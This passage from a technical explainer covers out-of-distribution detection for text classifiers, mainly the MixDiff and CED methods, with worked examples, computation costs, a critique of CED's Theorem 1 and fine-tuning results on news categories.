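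However, MixDiff performed poorly against deliberate attacks. When Heeyoung Lee and colleagues altered OOD images from CIFAR10 to make the classifier confident, the AUROC of entropy fell from about 0.90 to 0.14. Adding MixDiff raised it only to 0.32, still well below chance.

#### From pixels to sentences

Sentences have no obvious average, unlike images, which can be averaged pixel by pixel, so Heeyoung Lee and colleagues put one text after the other and let the model mix them internally. They tested this on four datasets of user requests, with entropy and three other output-based scores. AUROC improved in all sixteen combinations, by between 0.2 and 0.7 percentage points. On Banking77, which covers 77 types of banking request, the AUROC for entropy rose from 0.856 to 0.860.

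These text experiments were not training-free, because MixDiff needs a classifier's output and Heeyoung Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model to classify the ID requests. They also suggested that some auxiliaries might suit a particular input better than others, but left the selection to future work. CED needs no classifier and includes a rule for that selection.

### How CED chooses its exemplars

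*CED* ("Comparing Embedding Differences"; Hakyung Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) compares distances between embeddings, whereas MixDiff compares output probabilities. CED keeps the model frozen and can use RoBERTa, LLaMA or an embedding service that returns only vectors.

CED embeds the new input and finds the nearest ID class by measuring the Mahalanobis distance to each class mean. The balance question might be closest to the transfer class. CED uses the nearest class as the reference point in all later steps.

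The three exemplars in that class nearest to the input serve as the oracles. "Oracle" here means only a close known text, not a source of right answers. MixDiff drew its exemplars at random from the predicted class, which would be risky here because Uppaal and colleagues found that the classes of a frozen model can overlap almost completely. A random member of the nearest class could therefore be far from the input.

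**Take five auxiliaries.** An auxiliary should be far from the input and lie in the opposite direction from the oracle. Hakyung Lee and colleagues derive this preference from a simplified linear model. With $h(x)$ for the embedding of text $x$, the condition for input $t$, oracle $o$ and auxiliary $a$ is a negative dot product:

$$\big(h(t)-h(o)\big)\cdot\big(h(t)-h(a)\big)<0 .$$

This means that the lines from the input to the oracle and to the auxiliary form an angle of more than 90 degrees, so the input lies roughly between the two.

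CED appends each auxiliary to the input and to the oracle, then embeds the combined texts. For the balance question, one pair might be "What is my balance? I lost my card." and "Send £50 to Anna. I lost my card."

#### Opposite directions in two dimensions

The eight reference requests from the earlier two-dimensional example show how the rule works. Request A is at (7, 5). Its nearest class is transfers, and its three closest transfer requests are at (6, 5), (4, 4) and (4, 6). The oracle at (6, 5) is directly to the left of A, so a suitable auxiliary must be to the right. The lost-card requests at (8, 0), (10, 1) and (8, 2) all qualify. The one at (8, 0) is farthest from A, followed closely by the one at (10, 1).

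For the oracle at (4, 4), which is both below and to the left of A, only the lost-card request at (10, 1) has a negative dot product. The suitable auxiliaries therefore vary by oracle, which affects how much computation the method needs.

Request B, at (4, 8), is a harder case because it lies above every reference request. Its three oracles and all the possible auxiliaries are therefore below it, and no possible auxiliary has a negative dot product with any of the oracles. This should be less of a problem for same-domain shifts, which CED is mainly meant for, because OOD inputs there tend to lie among the ID ones.

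#### Opposite directions in hundreds of dimensions

A strict rule could also leave too few auxiliaries in a real embedding space. Three random points from an evenly spread cloud in hundreds of dimensions almost always form a nearly equilateral triangle, so the angle at the input is about 60 degrees and the dot product is positive. Real embeddings form clusters, so wider angles do occur, but some inputs may still have fewer than five exemplars beyond 90 degrees.

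Saghir, who adapted CED for his own experiments, describes a ranking that avoids this difficulty. For each oracle, it computes the cosine of the angle between $h(t)-h(o)$ and $h(t)-h(a)$ for every candidate. It keeps the 100 candidates with the lowest cosines, then picks the five farthest from the input.

This always produces five auxiliaries if the reference set is large enough, but they need not be opposite the oracle. For request B, whose oracle is at (4, 6), the candidate with the lowest cosine is at (10, 1). Its cosine is 0.76, an angle of about 41 degrees, so it lies in roughly the same direction as the oracle.

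The direction rule is also less selective when the reference set is small. The 100 texts with the lowest cosines are an extreme group among 15,000, but they are half of a set of 200, so the final choice then depends more on distance than on direction. Saghir used between 200 and 250 reference texts in his main experiments, so his version applied the direction rule only loosely. The same would be true for the bank, which has a few hundred past requests.

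### The score, term by term

CED averages the following expression over all $M$ oracles and all $N$ auxiliaries:

$$\text{CED}(t)=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{o}\sum_{a}\Big(d(t)-\alpha\,d(o)+\beta\,\big[d(t\oplus a)-d(o\oplus a)\big]\Big).$$

Here $d$ is the underlying distance score (the CED paper calls it $h$), and $t\oplus a$ is the text made by joining $t$ and $a$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two corrections. If both are zero, the score is just $d$. As in the previous examples, a higher score means a more anomalous input. Saghir notes that the original code has the opposite sign because it uses a negative squared distance as confidence that an input is ID.

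**The input's own distance, $d(t)$,** is what an ordinary distance-based detector would report.

**The oracle term, $-\alpha\,d(o)$,** adjusts the score for how unusual the closest known texts are. A genuine but oddly worded transfer request may be far from the centre of the transfer class. If the bank has similar wordings on record, the request's nearest neighbours are far from the centre too, and subtracting their distance lowers its score. An OOD input at the same distance may have no similar requests near it, so its nearest transfer requests are closer to the centre and less is subtracted from its score.

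The joined term, $\beta[d(t\oplus a)-d(o\oplus a)]$, compares the input $t$ with the oracle $o$ after appending the same auxiliary text $a$ to both. The auxiliary may well move any text a long way. In a model that reads from left to right, the last token is part of the auxiliary, and the input affects that token's vector only through attention. Subtracting the oracle's result removes much of the effect the auxiliary would have on any text.

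With Mahalanobis distance, CED measures every distance in the expression to the class nearest to the input alone, even if the joined text is closer to another class. If it instead used the nearest class for each distance, a text that moved from the middle of one class to the middle of another could appear not to have moved.

#### A worked example

In this example, one input is OOD and the other is ID, but both have a distance of 10, so plain distance cannot separate them. The other numbers are invented averages over the oracles and auxiliaries, with $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.2$, as in Saghir's version.

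| | OOD input | ID input |
|---|---|---|
| Input alone, $d(t)$ | 10 | 10 |
| Oracle alone, $d(o)$ | 9 | 9.8 |
| Input joined to auxiliary, $d(t\oplus a)$ | 14 | 12.1 |
| Oracle joined to auxiliary, $d(o\oplus a)$ | 12 | 12 |
| CED score | 4.10 | 3.16 |

For the OOD input, the score is 10 − 0.7 × 9 + 0.2 × (14 − 12) = 10 − 6.3 + 0.4 = 4.10. For the ID input, it is 10 − 0.7 × 9.8 + 0.2 × (12.1 − 12) = 10 − 6.86 + 0.02 = 3.16. The OOD input's score is 0.94 higher, so CED now ranks it as more anomalous.

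Most of that gap comes from the oracle term, which does not depend on joining texts and contributes 0.7 × (9.8 − 9) = 0.56. The joined term contributes the remaining 0.38.

Only 0.22 of the 0.38 is new information, because the joined term compares where the two texts end up rather than how far they moved. Before joining, the OOD input was already 1 unit farther out than its oracle, and the ID input was 0.2 units farther out than its own. If the auxiliary had moved every text by the same amount, the joined term would still have contributed 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16. The other 0.22 arises because the auxiliary moved the texts by different amounts. The OOD input moved by 4 and its oracle by 3, while the ID input moved by 2.1 and its oracle by 2.2.

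These proportions depend on invented numbers, so they don't show how CED behaves on real data. But they do show that a good result for the full score would not by itself prove that joining texts helps. The oracle term needs only the embeddings of stored texts, which an operator can compute in advance, while the joined term accounts for nearly all the extra computation.

#### When the oracle term does nothing

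The oracle term can help only if some reference texts are farther from their class mean than others. In the two-dimensional example, all eight reference requests have a squared distance of exactly 2 from their class mean, so the term would subtract 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 from every new request's score and leave the ranking unchanged.

Something similar can happen with real texts when there are fewer reference texts than embedding dimensions. The covariance matrix then fits the reference texts so closely that nearly all of them appear equally far from their class means, as long as the classes are similar in size and the correction that makes the matrix invertible is small. This could happen to a bank with 200 past requests and 768-dimensional embeddings.

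With nearest-neighbour distance, each oracle's closest neighbour is itself, at a distance of zero, because the oracle is in the reference set. When $k = 1$, the oracle term is therefore zero unless the operator excludes the oracle from its own search.

The operator also has to set $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Hakyung Lee and colleagues searched values between 0 and 1. As with other tuned detectors, choosing the values with the best AUROC requires examples labelled as OOD.

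### What joining does to a request

Hakyung Lee and colleagues illustrate CED with "Give me the current town", an OOD query from the ROSTD dataset. The frozen model places the query nearest to the class for finding the weather, presumably because many weather requests have the same form. One of the query's oracles is "Give me the current weather in provo", and the auxiliary is a request to snooze an alarm for fifteen minutes.

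When the town query is joined to the alarm request, its predicted class changes from weather to snoozing alarms. The weather request stays in the weather class when joined to the same text. The two requests looked alike on their own, but the town query had a weaker connection to the weather class, so adding the alarm request was enough to change its prediction.

The CED paper gives six such cases from three datasets. The table shows the nearest class for each input alone, for the input joined to an auxiliary, and for an oracle joined to the same auxiliary.

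| Input | Alone | Input joined | Oracle joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current town (OOD, ROSTD) | Find weather | Snooze alarm | Find weather |
| Chance of severe weather (ID, ROSTD) | Find weather | Find weather | Find weather |
| Fee for a transfer (OOD, Banking77) | Failed transfer | Cancel transfer | Failed transfer |
| Card has not arrived (ID, Banking77) | Card arrival | Change PIN | Change PIN |
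| Highest-rated Android phones (OOD, CLINC150) | Restaurant suggestion | Transactions | Restaurant suggestion |
| Spanish word for "pasta" (ID, CLINC150) | Spelling | Transfer | Transfer |

Hakyung Lee and colleagues say that OOD queries often change class when joined to an auxiliary, while ID queries and oracles are more stable. Their examples don't quite fit this description, since two of the three ID inputs also change class. One, a customer's query about a card that has not arrived, moves to the class for changing a PIN because the auxiliary is about changing a PIN.

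The two groups in the table differ in whether the input and its oracle end up in the same class, which they do in all three ID cases and in none of the OOD cases. A detector that flagged every change of class would have rejected the customer waiting for her card. The MixDiff experiment also showed the need for a comparison, since disturbing the input without one added nothing.

The pasta question also shows that an input and its oracle can move together even when the nearest class is the wrong one. It is a request for a translation, but the frozen model places it nearest to the spelling class, and its oracle is a question about how to spell "rambunctious".

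The table only illustrates the score, because CED uses the distance to the original class and does not count changes of class. A text can change class after a small move, or move far and stay in the same class. Six selected examples also cannot show how often the pattern occurs.

#### An example with generated text

Hakyung Lee and colleagues also apply the procedure to hallucinations, statements by a language model that are false or have no basis in its source. They treat hallucinated text as OOD and choose both the oracles and the auxiliaries from Wikipedia articles. They avoid the training data here because it may contain hallucinations, which joining would introduce into the comparison. They average the vectors of all tokens instead of using the last token's vector.

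In an example from Hakyung Lee and colleagues, the hallucinated passage makes false claims about a recording studio in a house in Liverpool. The oracle is about a British archaeologist, and the auxiliary is about backmasking, the technique of recording sounds backwards. They point out that the oracle shares a British connection with the studio, and they describe the auxiliary as less relevant. Most readers would probably find the auxiliary more relevant, since it is also about sound recording, but texts that are close in an embedding space are not always close in subject.

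CED scored the passage 15.3% higher than Mahalanobis distance did. That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because detection improves only if hallucinated passages rank higher relative to accurate ones.

### Labels and model passes

Like the Mahalanobis detector, CED uses class labels to compute the class means and covariance, but it also uses them to restrict the oracles to the nearest class. A bank without labels could treat all its requests as one class, as Saghir does in his adaptation, so that the oracles are the three nearest requests of any type. An experiment with MixDiff suggests that going without labels might not worsen detection much. Heeyoung Lee and colleagues replaced their labelled exemplars with unlabelled images whose output probabilities were most similar to those of the input. The average AUROC was 0.897, compared with 0.899 with labels. But those probabilities came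 from a classifier that had been given the class names, and a frozen language model that only produces embeddings doesn't provide such probabilities.

The larger practical cost is the number of times the model has to run. A plain distance needs one pass through the model for each new input. With three oracles and five auxiliaries, CED needs many more:

| Texts to embed | Same auxiliaries for all oracles | Separate auxiliaries for each oracle |
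|---|---|---|
| Input alone | 1 | 1 |
| Input joined to auxiliaries | 5 | up to 15 |
| Oracles joined to auxiliaries | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 21 | up to 31 |
| Total if every oracle–auxiliary pair is already stored | 6 | up to 16 |

The procedure Saghir describes belongs in the right-hand column because it ranks the auxiliaries separately for each oracle. The count can be lower than 31 because two oracles may lead to the same auxiliary. These counts exclude the embeddings of the individual exemplars, which the operator computes once in advance.

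The last row of the table is realistic only for a small reference set. The embedding of an oracle joined to an auxiliary doesn't depend on the new input, so the operator can store and reuse it. There are at most 39,800 ordered pairs with 200 past requests, but about 225 million with the 15,000 training requests of CLINC150. An operator with that much data would do better to store pairs as they come up, and the saving would then depend on how often pairs recur.

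MixDiff can avoid this problem by using a fixed set of auxiliaries. Heeyoung Lee and colleagues point out that the exemplar side can then be computed before any input arrives. CED loses this advantage when it chooses auxiliaries to suit each input.

However, MixDiff doesn't necessarily need less computation overall. With the settings for its main image experiments (14 auxiliaries and 7 proportions), it makes 98 extra passes for every new image, although it started to improve on entropy with only two. In either method, the mixtures that contain the new input don't depend on one another, so the model can process them in parallel, which reduces the delay but not the computation. An operator who pays an embedding service for each text would still pay for each of these mixtures.

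Joining texts also makes the input longer. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the length, so doubling the length requires about four times as much. This hardly matters for one-line banking requests, but Heeyoung Lee and colleagues warn that joining long documents may not be possible.

Averaging the stored embeddings of two images, instead of the images themselves, adds almost no computation. With entropy, this gave an average AUROC of 0.900, about the same as mixing the images. A similar version of CED would need only one pass for each new request, but it would lose any information the model gets from processing the two texts together. We can't tell from the image result how much that information helps with text.

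## Why combining should separate the two groups, and where the proof fails

Hakyung Lee and colleagues give a mathematical argument for why joining texts should help. In Proposition 1, they treat a joined text as a weighted mixture of its two parts. In Theorem 1, they use that mixture to state which auxiliaries raise the score of an OOD input that plain distance would miss. The mixture is only a rough description of what a language model computes, and the theorem is false as printed. The same equations still show how an auxiliary can help, but the explanation is simpler than the theorem.

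### A joined text as a weighted mixture

The argument starts from attention, the step that adds information from other tokens to a token's vector. Attention assigns a positive weight to every token that the current token can attend to, then takes a weighted average of the vectors those tokens supply. If the text has two parts, averaging within each part and then taking a weighted average of the two results gives the same answer.

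He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, used this fact to analyse prefix tuning, which adapts a frozen model by adding trained vectors in front of the text. For a token $q$ that can see both an input $T$ and an auxiliary $A$, the identity is

$$\text{Attn}(q;\,T\oplus A)=\lambda(q)\,\text{Attn}(q;\,T)+\big(1-\lambda(q)\big)\,\text{Attn}(q;\,A),$$

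where $\lambda(q)$ is the share of the token's attention that goes to $T$.

Suppose a token gives weights of 3 and 1 to two words of the balance question, and weights of 2 and 2 to two words of the lost-card report. The four words have the values 10, 2, 4 and 0, in that order. The overall weighted average is (30 + 2 + 8 + 0) / 8 = 5. The average is 8 within the question and 2 within the report. Each part has half the total weight, so the overall average is the midpoint of 8 and 2.

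Proposition 1 goes much further than this identity. It represents the whole joined text as a single point, $\lambda t+(1-\lambda)a$, where $t$ is the input, $a$ is the auxiliary and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. It then approximates the distance score of that point. With $\psi(\lambda)=d(\lambda t+(1-\lambda)a)$, the approximation is

$$\psi(\lambda)\approx\psi(1)+(\lambda-1)\,\psi'(1)+\tfrac12(\lambda-1)^2\,\psi''(1).$$

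The first term, $\psi(1)$, is the input's own distance, and the other two terms describe the effect of the auxiliary. The error shrinks faster than $(\lambda-1)^2$ as $\lambda$ approaches 1, so the approximation is most reliable when the auxiliary has little influence.

The expansion comes from the MixDiff paper. Heeyoung Lee and colleagues averaged images pixel by pixel, so their mixed image was exactly $\lambda t+(1-\lambda)a$ and they needed no argument about attention. Hakyung Lee and colleagues add the attention identity to extend the result to text.

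### What a single weight leaves out

The share $\lambda(q)$ differs from token to token. Another word in the balance question might give weights of 6 and 1 to the question and 0.5 and 0.5 to the report, making its share 7/8 instead of 1/2. The share also differs between layers and between attention heads, which are the separate attention computations that each layer runs in parallel.

The proof of Proposition 1 partly allows for this. It uses one weight for the tokens of the first text and another for those of the second, and both weights depend on the combined text. It then replaces them with one constant. Theorem 1 requires that constant to be the same whether the auxiliary follows the input or the oracle. But a model might well attend less to "Give me the current town" than to a real weather request when an alarm request follows. If so, the difference in weights could itself help detection,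 and the theorem could not account for it.

The identity also covers only the output of one attention head. In the standard architecture that He and colleagues describe, each layer then passes the result through a small network that sets negative numbers to zero. The layer also adds back earlier vectors and rescales. Applying these steps to a mixture of two inputs does not generally give the same mixture of their two outputs. By the second layer, the words of the question may also carry information from the report, in which case the "question" part of the mixture is no longer what the model would have computed for the question alone.

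In a left-to-right model, tokens in the first text cannot attend to the second, as the attention formula in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) shows. In "What is my balance? I lost my card.", $\lambda$ is therefore exactly 1 in every layer for every token of the question, and only the tokens of the second sentence can attend to both sentences.

In his left-to-right version of CED, Saghir takes the embedding from the last token, which belongs to the auxiliary, the lost-card report. For that token, $\lambda$ is the share of its attention that goes to the balance question, and the method doesn't prevent this share from being small.

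Mean pooling, which CED uses for hallucinations, comes closer to the proposition. When $n$ input tokens are followed by $m$ auxiliary tokens in a left-to-right model, the pooled vector is a weighted average of the input's embedding, which the auxiliary doesn't change, and the mean vector of the auxiliary's tokens. The input's embedding has weight $n/(n+m)$, so the weights depend on the lengths of the two texts. The auxiliary tokens' vectors also depend on the input, so their mean isn't the embedding the auxiliary would have on its own.

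Hakyung Lee and colleagues tested whether order matters. On AGNews, a collection of news articles on four topics, changing the position of the auxiliary lowered AUROC only from 0.736 to 0.735. They ran this test on RoBERTa, in which every token attends to both texts whatever their order. The result is weak evidence about LLaMA, where changing the order also changes which text the last token belongs to.

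### What the theorem claims

Theorem 1 concerns what Hakyung Lee and colleagues call a hard OOD sample. By their Definition 1, an OOD input is hard if some oracle has a higher distance score than the input itself:

$$d(o)>d(t).$$

The balance question would be hard in this sense if it were closer to the centre of the transfer class than one of the transfer requests nearest to it. Measured by plain distance, it would then seem more typical of transfers than a real transfer request. This inequality alone does not identify OOD inputs, because a genuine request can also be closer to the centre than its oracle.

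The theorem simplifies the setting a great deal. The model is linear and reduces each text to a single number, so all texts lie on a line. There is one oracle and one auxiliary, and $\alpha=\beta=1$. Let $t$, $o$ and $a$ now stand for positions on that line, measured from the mean of the class nearest to the input. The theorem states that a hard OOD input has a CED score above its plain distance score if three conditions hold:

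- $t-o$ is positive and close to zero.
- $t>(2+\sqrt2)(t-o)$, where $2+\sqrt2$ is about 3.41.
- $t-a$ is negative and satisfies

$$t-a<\frac{3+2\sqrt2+\lambda^2-6\lambda-2\sqrt2\,\lambda}{2\lambda(\lambda-1)}\,(t-o).$$

At $\lambda=0.5$, the last condition becomes $t-a<-3.33\,(t-o)$. The auxiliary and the oracle must lie on opposite sides of the input, with the auxiliary more than 3.33 times as far from the input as the oracle is. This is the theoretical support for CED's rule of choosing distant auxiliaries in the opposite direction from the oracle.

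Heeyoung Lee and colleagues had proposed a weaker theorem for MixDiff. It states only that a suitable auxiliary exists and gives no way to recognise one.

### The score on a line

The claim is easy to check, because on a line the CED score reduces to a short formula. Let the class have mean 0 and variance 1, so that the squared Mahalanobis distance of a point $x$ is simply $x^2$. The approximation in Proposition 1 is exact here, since the model is linear and the distance is a square. The score is

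$$\text{CED}=t^2-o^2+\big(\lambda t+(1-\lambda)a\big)^2-\big(\lambda o+(1-\lambda)a\big)^2 .$$

The first two terms equal $(t-o)(t+o)$. The last two are also a difference of squares, and they equal $\lambda(t-o)\big[\lambda(t+o)+2(1-\lambda)a\big]$. Adding them gives

$$\text{CED}=(t-o)\,\big[(1+\lambda^2)(t+o)+2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,a\big].$$

So the score is the signed gap between the input and its oracle, multiplied by a factor that grows with $a$. The checks below are original arithmetic based on this formula, not taken from the CED paper.

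### The theorem leaves out the hard inputs

The theorem's first two conditions contradict Definition 1. They require $t-o$ to be positive and less than $0.293t$, so $t$ is positive and the oracle must lie between $0.707t$ and $t$. This puts the oracle closer to the class mean than the input is, but Definition 1 requires it to be farther away. No hard input can therefore meet these conditions, at least for the oracle that the theorem uses.

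The mistake comes from one step in the proof. Hardness means $t^2<o^2$, but the proof uses the weaker inequality $t^2<2o^2$. For a positive gap, this has two ranges of solutions:

$$t<(2-\sqrt2)(t-o)\qquad\text{or}\qquad t>(2+\sqrt2)(t-o).$$

A truly hard input must satisfy $t<0.5\,(t-o)$. Every such input falls in the left-hand range, because 0.5 is less than $2-\sqrt2\approx0.59$. The theorem keeps the right-hand range, which contains none of these inputs.

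### The bound on the auxiliary is too weak

Even without the requirement of hardness, the conclusion doesn't follow. Take an input at 10, an oracle at 9, an auxiliary at 14 and $\lambda=0.5$. The gap is 1, and 10 is well above 3.41. The auxiliary is 4 units beyond the input, more than the 3.33 that the bound requires. The CED score is

$$1\times\big[1.25\times19+0.5\times14\big]=30.75,$$

while the plain score is $10^2=100$. The theorem says that CED should be the larger of the two.

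For a positive gap, the correct condition for CED to exceed the plain score is

$$a>\frac{\dfrac{t^2}{t-o}-(1+\lambda^2)(t+o)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)}.$$

In the example, the auxiliary would have to lie beyond 152.5. The printed bound does not give this figure because it depends on the gap $t-o$ but not on the input's position $t$. It resembles what you get by substituting the smallest permitted value, $t=(2+\sqrt2)(t-o)$, into the proof's inequality. Even at that value, the auxiliary would have to be 5.33 times, not 3.33 times, as far from the input as the oracle is.

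The theorem requires $t-o$ to be close to zero, which makes the correct condition even harder to meet because it divides by $t-o$. With the input still at 10 but the oracle at 9.9, the auxiliary would have to lie beyond 1,950. The class has a standard deviation of 1, so no plausible reference text would be that far out.

### A hard case in which the auxiliary helps

The intended effect does occur for inputs that are hard by Definition 1. In one example, again with $\lambda=0.5$, the balance question is at 0.3, its closest transfer request is at −0.7 and a lost-card report is at 4.3. The question's plain score is only 0.09, while its oracle's is 0.49.

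Subtracting the oracle's squared distance at first lowers the score to 0.09 − 0.49 = −0.40. The joined texts lie at distances of 2.3 for the question and 1.8 for the oracle, which adds 2.3² − 1.8² = 2.05. The CED score is therefore −0.40 + 2.05 = 1.65, far above the plain score of 0.09.

Suppose that a genuine transfer request is also at 0.3, but its oracle is at 0.25. Plain distance gives both this request and the balance question a score of 0.09, so it can't separate them. With the same auxiliary, the transfer request's CED score is only 0.14, so CED ranks the balance question as much more anomalous.

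The position of the auxiliary is crucial here, as the following scores show:

| Auxiliary | OOD input at 0.3, oracle at −0.7 | ID input at 0.3, oracle at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| −4.3 | −2.65 | −0.07 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| 4.3 | 1.65 | 0.14 |
| 8.3 | 3.65 | 0.24 |

An auxiliary at −4.3 lies on the same side as the oracles and reverses the ranking. An auxiliary at 1 is on the correct side but too close for the OOD input to rank first. The OOD input ranks first only when the auxiliary is beyond about 1.13, and its lead grows steadily as the auxiliary moves farther out.

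An auxiliary on the opposite side of the input from the oracle doesn't always raise the score, because the formula measures $a$ from the class mean, not from the input. For example, if the input is at −5 and its oracle is at −6, an auxiliary at −3 still has a negative term in the score. It would have to lie past the class mean to raise the score. CED prefers the farthest candidates, which makes this more likely but does not guarantee it.

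The separation in the table comes from the distance between each input and its oracle. This distance is 1 for the balance question and 0.05 for the genuine request, and a distant auxiliary increases the effect of this distance on the score. A detector that measured only the distance to the nearest stored request would also separate the two. If a genuine but unusual request also had its oracle at −0.7, it would score 1.65 too. The explanation therefore relies on the same assumption as nearest-neighbour detection, that OOD inputs tend to be farther from their closest exemplars than ID inputs are.

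The gap between the scores also depends on the two weights, both of which the theorem sets to 1. With Saghir's smaller weights and the auxiliary at 4.3, the balance question scores 0.16 and the genuine request 0.07. The order is still right, but the gap shrinks from about 1.5 to 0.09.

### Why the distance has to be squared

The auxiliary enlarges the gap only because the distance is squared. Adding the same amount to two numbers keeps their difference the same but changes the difference between their squares. With ordinary distance $|x|$ in place of $x^2$, the balance question would score 0.10 and the genuine request 0.075, whether the auxiliary was at 4.3 or 8.3.

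Heeyoung Lee and colleagues found a similar cancellation in MixDiff when they extended their theorem to the maximum logit, the largest of a classifier's raw outputs before conversion to probabilities. As they acknowledge, the auxiliary drops out of the result in their two-class linear model. What remains is positive only if the classifier is more confident about the exemplar than about the input. Their definition of a hard OOD input requires the reverse, so this proof has the same kind of mismatch as the one for CED.

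Theorem 1 covers only the squared Mahalanobis distance, but CED can also use nearest-neighbour distance. Explaining why combining should help with that distance would require a different argument.

With several dimensions the square has another consequence. If the class has the same spread in every direction and the units make that spread 1, the auxiliary enters the score only through the term

$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\;a\cdot(t-o).$$

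An auxiliary contributes nothing, however far away it is, if the direction to it from the class mean is perpendicular to the line between oracle and input. This gives some support to CED's direction rule. The term is also linear in $a$, so for a given oracle, five auxiliaries have the same effect as one at their average position. If a real model gains from using several, the gain must come from something the linear model omits.

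### An input compared with itself

Even with its conditions corrected, the theorem would not show that CED improves detection. It compares an OOD input's CED score with the same input's plain score, but a detector has to rank OOD inputs above ID ones. Adding 1 to every score would satisfy the theorem's inequality for every input without changing AUROC.

The genuine transfer request also satisfies the inequality, because its CED score of 0.14 is higher than its plain score of 0.09. The formula implies that a distant enough auxiliary on the correct side will raise the CED score of any input, ID or OOD, above its plain score, unless the input and its oracle are at the same point.

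CED can also detect an input that doesn't satisfy the inequality. The input at 10 scored 30.75 instead of 100, which refutes the theorem but causes no trouble for an operator, because the genuine request at 0.3 scores far lower, at 0.38, with the same auxiliary at 14.

### The toy simulations

Hakyung Lee and colleagues support the theorem with two simulations. In one, they draw points from a one-dimensional Gaussian and place a hard OOD input close to the class mean. They then vary the auxiliary, with the oracle first on one side of the input and then on the other. For both oracle positions, the score rises as the auxiliary moves away from the input in the direction opposite the oracle.

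Their other simulation uses three Gaussian clusters in two dimensions. They train a linear model on two of the clusters and treat the third, which lies between the other two, as OOD. For a chosen OOD point, the auxiliaries that give a positive CED score tend to lie opposite the oracle, and the more distant ones give higher scores. The pattern is the same for $\lambda$ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

Both results agree with the formula for the line, in which the score grows in proportion to $a$ when the other positions are fixed. The factor $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$ is positive for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, so the direction of the effect should not depend on $\lambda$. The one-dimensional simulation also uses the kind of input that the theorem wrongly excludes. But both simulations give scores only for an OOD input as the auxiliary changes, not for ID inputs. They confirm that a distant auxiliary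 can raise a score, which the formula already implies for both groups.

### What a linear model cannot explain

In a linear model, joining two texts adds no information beyond their separate embeddings. The embedding of the joined text is exactly $\lambda$ times one embedding plus $1-\lambda$ times the other, so an operator who knew $\lambda$ could compute it from stored vectors without running the model on the joined text. The version of CED that averages embeddings instead of joining texts would give identical scores.

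This rules out the effect that motivated CED. In a linear model, two texts with identical embeddings still have identical embeddings after each is joined to the same third text, and if their embeddings differ slightly, the difference after joining can only be proportional to the original one. If joining "Give me the current town" to an alarm request yields new information about it, that information must come from the changing attention weights and the nonlinear steps, which the theorem leaves out.

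## The view that a detector needs training or the model's own probabilities

CED keeps the model frozen, but the model can instead be trained on the ID data. Training changes its embeddings and, in some cases, also gives it usable probabilities. Fine-tuning made detection worse on most out-of-domain pairs. A bank's balance questions are a different problem because they come from the same customers and use the same vocabulary as the requests the bank supports.

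### News categories the model never trained on

Uppaal and colleagues tested this kind of shift with their HuffPost split. The OOD categories included sports, travel, science and food. They trained RoBERTa-base for ten epochs on about 65,000 news items from the other categories, then measured distances as before. Their main table repeats the contrastive results in the row for cross-entropy, apparently by mistake, but their epoch-by-epoch results list the two separately:

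| Model | Nearest neighbour: AUROC | FPR95 | Mahalanobis: AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.816 | 84.5% | 0.550 | 93.9% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.924 | 48.9% | 0.887 | 47.9% |
| Task-adaptive pretraining | 0.918 | 51.3% | 0.875 | 50.2% |
| Contrastive plus cross-entropy | 0.925 | 46.5% | 0.877 | 46.5% |

This is the best argument for training. Mahalanobis distance on the frozen model is nearly useless here, since it does little better than random scores, which would give an FPR95 of 95%. All three kinds of fine-tuning cut the share of missed OOD items to about half, which is still far too many for an operator who has to catch most of them.

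The frozen model fails because ID and OOD items overlap. Its class centres are only 3.1 degrees apart, while a typical item lies 9.2 degrees from its own centre. On average, an OOD item is 0.14 degrees farther from the nearest class centre than an ID item. One epoch of fine-tuning widens this gap to between 7.5 and 12.5 degrees, depending on the objective.

The overlap isn't complete, since nearest-neighbour distance reaches an AUROC of 0.816. The small neighbourhoods around individual items must contain some information about the categories that the class centres don't capture. This matters for CED, which uses class means to choose the nearest class and therefore its oracles.

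Training helps here for much the same reason that it hurt before, because OOD texts tend to land between the new class clusters. That brought entailment pairs closer to the newsgroup posts. A sports story starts out among the other news stories, so moving it into a gap between clusters makes it easier to detect.

However, an out-of-distribution input may not land in a gap between the known classes, because training on labels only teaches the model to tell those classes apart. If a bank trains its model on transfers and lost cards, the model never has to distinguish a transfer from a balance question and could map both to the same place.

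### What the labels do during training

Cross-entropy training adds an output layer, or classification head, that computes one number per class, called a logit. If $f_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$ and $y$ is the correct class, the loss for one text is

$$-\log\frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_c e^{f_c(x)}} .$$

The fraction is the probability the model gives the correct class. Raising it requires embeddings that a simple output layer can sort by class, which indirectly pushes the classes apart.

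Supervised contrastive training acts on the embeddings themselves. For a text $i$ with a scaled embedding $z_i$, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}} .$$

Here $P(i)$ contains the texts in the same class as text $i$, and $A(i)$ contains all the texts in the comparison. The loss falls as text $i$ moves closer to its own class and away from the others. A low temperature $\tau$ gives the closest texts from other classes more weight in the loss.

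Uppaal and colleagues gave the contrastive loss twice the weight of the cross-entropy loss. In the table, adding the contrastive loss improves only slightly on cross-entropy alone, and the results come from single runs, so the improvement may be noise. The temperature $\tau$ had a larger effect, with nearest-neighbour FPR95 on the news split ranging from 47.0% to 60.6% across ten values. They used batches of only four texts. If the comparisons stayed within a batch, many texts would have had no other text from their own class to be compared with, which could explain why the contrastive loss added so little.

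Most of the benefit came in the first epoch of cross-entropy training, after which nearest-neighbour FPR95 was 48.1%, slightly better than after ten epochs. The later epochs raised news classification accuracy from 74.5% to 89.0% but did not improve detection of new categories. Stopping early would therefore limit the damage to out-of-domain detection without worsening same-domain detection.

An operator who keeps a frozen copy of the model alongside the fine-tuned one could cover both kinds of shift by flagging a request if either model's detector flags it. If each threshold accepts 97.5% of ID requests, at least 95% will pass both.

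### Softmax confidence and energy

A classifier also offers a detection score that needs no reference embeddings. Maximum softmax probability is the probability of the most likely class:

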